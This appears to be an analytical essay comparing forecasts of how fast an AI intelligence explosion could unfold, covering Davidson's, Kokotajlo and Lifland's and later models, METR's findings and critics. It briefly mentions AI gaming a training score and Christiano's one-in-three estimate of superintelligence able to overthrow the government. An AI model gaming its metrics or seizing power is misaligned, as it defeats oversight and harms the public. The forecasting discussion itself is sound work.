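Even if METR is entirely right, r isn't necessarily above 1, because extra research speeds up progress whatever the value of r. Whether the faster pace lasts depends on how AI's contribution changes afterwards.

Suppose software has been improving 3× a year while total research effort has also grown 3× a year, so r is 1. AI then doubles research effort. The table compares a case where AI's contribution stays at 2× with one where it triples every year, to 6×, 18× and so on.

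| Software improvement | AI's contribution stays at 2× | AI's contribution triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5× | 9× |
| Year 2 | 3.4× | 9× |
| Year 3 | 3.1× | 9× |

In both cases, progress is twice as fast at the start (9× a year instead of 3×). With a one-off gain, researchers soon use up the easier ideas and the pace falls almost back to the old rate. The doubled pace lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing, as Cotra also argues.

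Even a lasting doubling is not a self-sustaining loop. In the second case, a 9× improvement in software makes further progress nine times as hard but only triples AI's contribution. The other factor of three comes from the usual growth in people and compute, so progress would slow if that growth stopped.

Jones's equation gives a simple rule for cases like this. Let s be the strength of the feedback from better software to more research, as a fraction of the strength at which the loop could sustain itself. If s stays constant and the usual research inputs keep growing steadily, software progress eventually settles at

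speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Progress becomes twice as fast when s is 0.5, as in the example, and five times as fast when s is 0.8. The speed-up grows without limit as s approaches 1. If the loop needs to be 5–10 times stronger, as Naam estimates, the lasting speed-up would be only about 1.1–1.25×. Cotra estimates that software progress is 2–3 times as fast. If that speed-up lasted and came entirely from AI, the loop would have half to two-thirds of the necessary strength.

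A year of data is too little to show that the pace has settled. Part of the recent gain may come from a one-time switch to coding agents, which would make the feedback loop look stronger than it is. The wait for new models to finish training would make it look weaker. The feedback could also strengthen as AI takes over more of the work.

Any estimate of r would also have to include AI's share of the research effort. If software improved 9× in a year while total effort grew 27×, r would be only 0.67.

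Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks, data that would let outsiders estimate r for this period.

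## How do forecasters turn these trends into a length for the transition?

METR's finding about Anthropic is a speed. To convert it into a length of time, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how much AI has to improve between the start and end of the takeoff, and a rule for how the speed changes along the way. Some forecasters measure the required improvement in effective compute and others in years of human research. The choice matters because nobody has observed the required improvement in either unit.

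### Davidson's 10,000-fold gap

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. His best guess was that the AI at the end would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the AI at the start. He then simulated how long developers would take to achieve that increase. In the simulation, investors spend more on chips and research as AI proves valuable, and AI does a growing share of the work of improving hardware and software. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

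If effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. The simulation takes 2.9 years, which requires average growth of about 24× a year, so its extra spending and automation shorten the transition by only about a year. The length depends much more on the guess about how large an increase is needed. At 24× a year, a 100-fold increase would take 1.5 years and a millionfold increase 4.4 years.

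According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson thought significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year of full automation. An online version of the model, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, uses somewhat different parameters and gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years, with human-level AI arriving in 2045. That date is much later than most forecasts from late 2026, but forecasters still use the basic method of dividing a distance by a changing speed.

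### A century of research in about a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would take to get from one AI milestone to the next with no help from AI and no increase in training compute. They then estimated how many times faster AI would make the research at each milestone, and ran a simulation in which the speed-up rises gradually from one milestone's value to the next.

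Their period starts with a superhuman coder, which they assumed would exist in March 2027, and ends with artificial superintelligence. A superhuman coder does the coding work of a company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The last column of the table gives a simplified version of their calculation, with only the median times and a speed-up assumed to grow by a steady percentage as research advances.

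| Step | Human research time (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5× to 25× | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25× to 250× | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250× to 2,000× | 2 months |

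On these figures, AI gets through 118 years of human research in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's full simulation gives a median of 13 months, partly because the long upper tails of the intervals pull the total up. (They also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, so that the first step would take no time.)

The estimated speed-up is only 5× because, although a superhuman coder might make coding 100 times as fast, people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The four-year estimate for the first step is based on a list of cases. If the missing skills need only new training environments, people might take about two years to build them. If the environments also need far more compute, or if the gap is a scientific problem and not just an engineering one, the step might take about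 five years.

The later steps are much harder to defend. Nobody has seen how quickly human researchers could improve a superintelligent AI researcher without using it, and an interval from 2.4 years to a million years is so wide that it provides almost no information. If the second step needed 380 years of human research instead of 19, it would take about six years instead of four months. The estimate of about a year for the whole takeoff is the least secure part of the forecast, with an 80% interval from three months to more than 70 years.

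In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Naam finds a far larger gap for work inside companies. For tasks AI completes 80% of the time, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times longer than those OpenAI reported and 114 times longer than Google's.

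### Simulating the software loop

In their August 2025 simulation, Davidson and Houlden measure progress from the point when AI research is fully automated and set no final milestone. They ask how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year. Compute stays fixed, so all the progress comes from software.

Each run of the simulation draws its inputs at random from ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose. Full automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The returns to software research, r, then determine whether the pace rises or falls, and progress slows as software approaches its ceiling. Software supplied about half of past AI progress, so achieving three years' worth of AI progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. The table also gives the average software speed-up that each outcome requires.

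| Outcome | Average software speed-up needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of AI progress within a year | 6× | About 60% |
| 10 years of AI progress within a year | 20× | About 20% |
| 3 years of AI progress within four months | 18× | About 40% |
| 10 years of AI progress within four months | 60× | About 10% |

Three years of progress roughly separates GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, or the first ChatGPT from o3. Here, the same amount of progress would start from systems that already match human experts in AI research. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. They give about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

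The 2026 simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which covers the wider economy as well as software, reaches a singularity in under six years. The singularity is the point at which the simulation's equations make technology infinite, not a particular AI capability. The simulation passes every finite level of technology before then, so superintelligence would also arrive in under six years, whatever level one sets for it. This holds only if growth follows the equations all the way to the singularity, which a minimum generation time or a ceiling on software would prevent.

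### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project had already changed its dates several times before METR's report. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. The group said this was largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Then coding agents improved faster than the group expected. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

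*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly in August but added a new method. The forecasters estimate the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, subtract 1 (since a factor of 1 means no help), and work out how long the remainder takes to double. They then extend that trend to find when the speedup would be as large as they expect from an Automated Coder.

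Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much further. From METR's report, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast by early November. METR had found growth 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the group's reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario reaches that figure only around April 2027. Reality was therefore five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, although it had trailed the scenario on most others.

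Even the most aggressive version of the August model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7× or more in November. Lifland and colleagues looked at changes to the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. The choice made in December 2025 is an obvious possible cause. If AI adds little to research until it has almost fully automated coding, few simulated histories will show a large speed-up this early.

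The 1.7× figure may also be wrong. METR's plausible range for the overall figure is 1.3 to 3. If AI still caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would be between about 1.2× and 2.6×, but outsiders can't check the 80%. The model assigned a 4% probability to a result that a partly secret report then appeared to show, so both the model and the report deserve some doubt.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

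| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
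| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |

The six dates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, because several methods depend on data from Anthropic and some use the same staff estimates or the same METR result. The first four methods don't account for AI speeding up progress further, which would make the real date earlier. The staff estimates could instead make the predicted dates too early, because people may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

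For the filtered model, the forecasters run their existing model many times with randomly drawn parameters, discard the runs that don't show a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026, and take the dates from the rest. Unlike the extrapolations, this method lets them include the feedback from automation. But it relies on rare runs of a model whose recent forecast was badly wrong, and the parameters that produced the right speed-up may still give wrong predictions for what follows.

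In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Epoch AI's autumn tests of research tasks suggest its taste was weaker than that, and if so, February 2027 is too early. The forecasters also found that requiring runs to show a 1.2× speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because AI's contribution had then grown more slowly than in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

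The update's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. For both to happen on that schedule, the step from the first to the second would have to take months.

### What if good judgement grows more slowly?

The length of that step depends heavily on skills that are hard to train. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures approach by splitting research taste into two skills, transfer and validity. Transfer is the ability to tell which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones, which a developer can check by running the large experiment. Validity is the ability to tell whether a better score reflects anything of real value. This is hard to check, and a model trained on the score may learn to game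 it.

In the AI Futures version, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, where a standard deviation measures how widely researchers' abilities are spread. Bodkin keeps that rate for transfer but has validity grow by only 0.5 standard deviations. This moves the forecast date for AI that beats experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

The wait, counted from when he published in November 2026, grows from about 7 months to 27. It is only about four times as long, even though validity improves at a sixth of the original rate, because other parts of the research continue to speed up. A forecaster who is confident about everything else in the model could still be off by 20 months because of this one number.

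Neither 0.5 nor 3 is a measurement of validity. Bodkin's model also has other features that the original lacks, such as researchers who divide their time between coding, judging experiments and supervising agents. But changing the rate back to 3 roughly reproduces the original date, so the choice of rate explains most of the difference. The evidence somewhat favors his choice, since AI has advanced fastest where computers can check the answers.

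### Two converts and their critics

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He expects AI to first match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He then expects automated research to make so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards.

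Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Critics point out that it did this without asking deep new questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them, whereas an AI company will use any trick that makes training cheaper, whether or not anyone understands it.

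He adds that many good ideas may already exist for a persistent searcher to combine. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because its central mechanism, attention, was already known. If the biggest advance of the past decade was that easy to reach, the next one might be too. This contradicts Anson Ho's suspicion that such ideas are rare because they are hard to find. One well-chosen example can't settle the disagreement, since every invention looks easier to reach in hindsight.

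The analogy is weakest on the compute needed to check a result. A computer can check a proof with little compute, but testing a training method takes a training run, and a method that helps only at scale needs a big one. AI agents also did a search very like Patel's in METR's NanoGPT test and found only small improvements. Those agents ran on models that are now a few generations old, so the result is a reason for caution more than a refutation.

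In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel calls it totally wrong to think that a model like GPT-6 can already automate white-collar work, and says that models lack basic learning abilities that people have. His forecast therefore depends on automated researchers finding what is missing.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking for himself. He also argues that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. If so, a lack of experience in the wider economy wouldn't hold it back for long.

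Christiano's old test for a slow takeoff uses only world output. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the takeoff could still count as slow by that test, but only because the economy took years to catch up with the technology.

The most detailed reply to these forecasts is Karthik Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He mainly objects that METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, while people who expect slow progress mostly doubt the step from an automated AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may need data from fields outside AI, and METR's report gives anyone who already believed this no reason to change their mind.

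This seems right, and it matters more for takeoff speed than the exact size of the speed-up. Patel and the AI Futures Project both assume that general expertise will follow quickly once research is automated. They may be correct, but Anthropic's experience with coding agents can't establish that.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI's contribution is as large as METR thinks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more compute for experiments. Twice the expected experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, according to the formulas Greenblatt uses.

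Under the same formulas, if experiment compute stayed on trend, AI would have to make staff about 4.7 times as fast to explain growth at 1.9 times the old rate. With twice as much compute, AI would have to make them only 2.7 times as fast. AI alone would then speed up overall progress by about 1.5×, compared with the 1.7× that the AI Futures Project used. The objection would therefore weaken the case for a very early date but not remove it. It also depends on Tadepalli's inference that there was extra compute, since Anthropic hasn't published the figures.

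He has another argument against the very large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI. Few researchers would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3×.

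That figure is too low for this purpose, though, because the question left out whatever help researchers would have had from GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant. The question also concerns OpenAI, and the two companies may differ. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

Tadepalli's evidence from competition is only suggestive. Google DeepMind's public models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring and had roughly caught up by November. If secret internal models were giving the leaders a decisive advantage in research, catching up should have been harder. But DeepMind might have improved for ordinary reasons, and Tadepalli accepts that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains.

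The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to the extrapolation from Anthropic's automation levels. Software companies still employ engineers even though AI writes nearly all their code, and the benefit to their customers is still unclear. He expects the same in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between that is hard to specify. The highest level on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. If Narayanan is right, a lower level reaching 100% would not mark the start of a sudden change.

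Some forecasters disagree less than the headlines suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and the sceptic Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that an explosion before 2029 would make AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz is between the two camps. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default.

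### The forecasts side by side

Most of the November forecasts give the time from the present until an event. That isn't strictly a takeoff length, so the table lists the two separately.

| Forecast | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of a takeoff** | | | |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | 2.9 years (0.8 to 12.5) |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | About 13 months (3 months to over 70 years) |
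| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Three years of AI progress later | Within a year (about 60%) |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere | Singularity | Under 6 years |
| **Time from November 2026** | | | |
| Lifland and colleagues, filtered model | Present | Superhuman AI researcher | 3 months (median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, overall judgement | Present | AI that beats top experts at virtually everything | Under 14 months (35–65%) |
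| ronbodkin | Present | The same | 27 months, or 7 if validity grows faster |
| Patel | Present | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Present | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year (one in three) |

Someone could accept both Davidson's 2.9 years and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 13 months, even though the first is nearly three times as long, because they measure different periods. Much of Davidson's period comes before the superhuman coder exists, and much of Kokotajlo and Lifland's comes after Davidson's has ended.

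### Are the models only guesses in disguise?

Critics often complain that such models turn a few hunches into charts and probabilities that look like findings, and the modellers concede much of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note in December 2025 saying that their takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among their model's limitations and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

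One can test the complaint by removing the feedback loop from Davidson and Houlden's headline result. Suppose software progress jumps at full automation and then stays at its new speed for a year. Three years of AI progress in that year would require a jump of at least 6×, and ten years would require at least 20×. Davidson and Houlden assume the jump is between 2× and 32×, with equal weight on each doubling, so the chances are 60% and 17%. Their full simulation, which includes the feedback loop, gives 57% and 18%.

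The one-year probabilities are almost exactly what the guess about the initial jump would give on its own. That guess draws on a survey of five researchers and a few other estimates, most of them between 5× and 28×. The loop, the returns to research and the ceiling make some runs faster and others slower. These effects roughly cancel over a year but matter more over four months. Without the loop, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be about 21% instead of 40%, and ten years of progress would be impossible.

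Forecasters also use judgement to set the thresholds. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder must handle, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. He then estimated that task lengths were doubling every four months, so that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may have been sensible, but a reader who saw only the new median would assume it came from extrapolating a trend.

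However, this complaint also applies to anyone who expects a slow takeoff, or none. They too have guessed how far AI has to go and how much automation will help, usually without writing their guesses down. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and also found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But these were forecasts of capabilities, and a good record on those is weak evidence about the speed of a transition that hasn't happened.

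Writing the guesses down also helps forecasters find which one matters most, as Bodkin did with validity, and notice when a model fails. The AI Futures Project knows that either its August model or METR is wrong only because the model gave a number for something that could happen within three months. The group can test its replacement model just as soon. In half of the filtered runs, a superhuman AI researcher exists by February 2027. If people at Anthropic are still choosing the experiments that spring, the group will have to explain why progress was slower than the new model predicted, the opposite of the August model's error.
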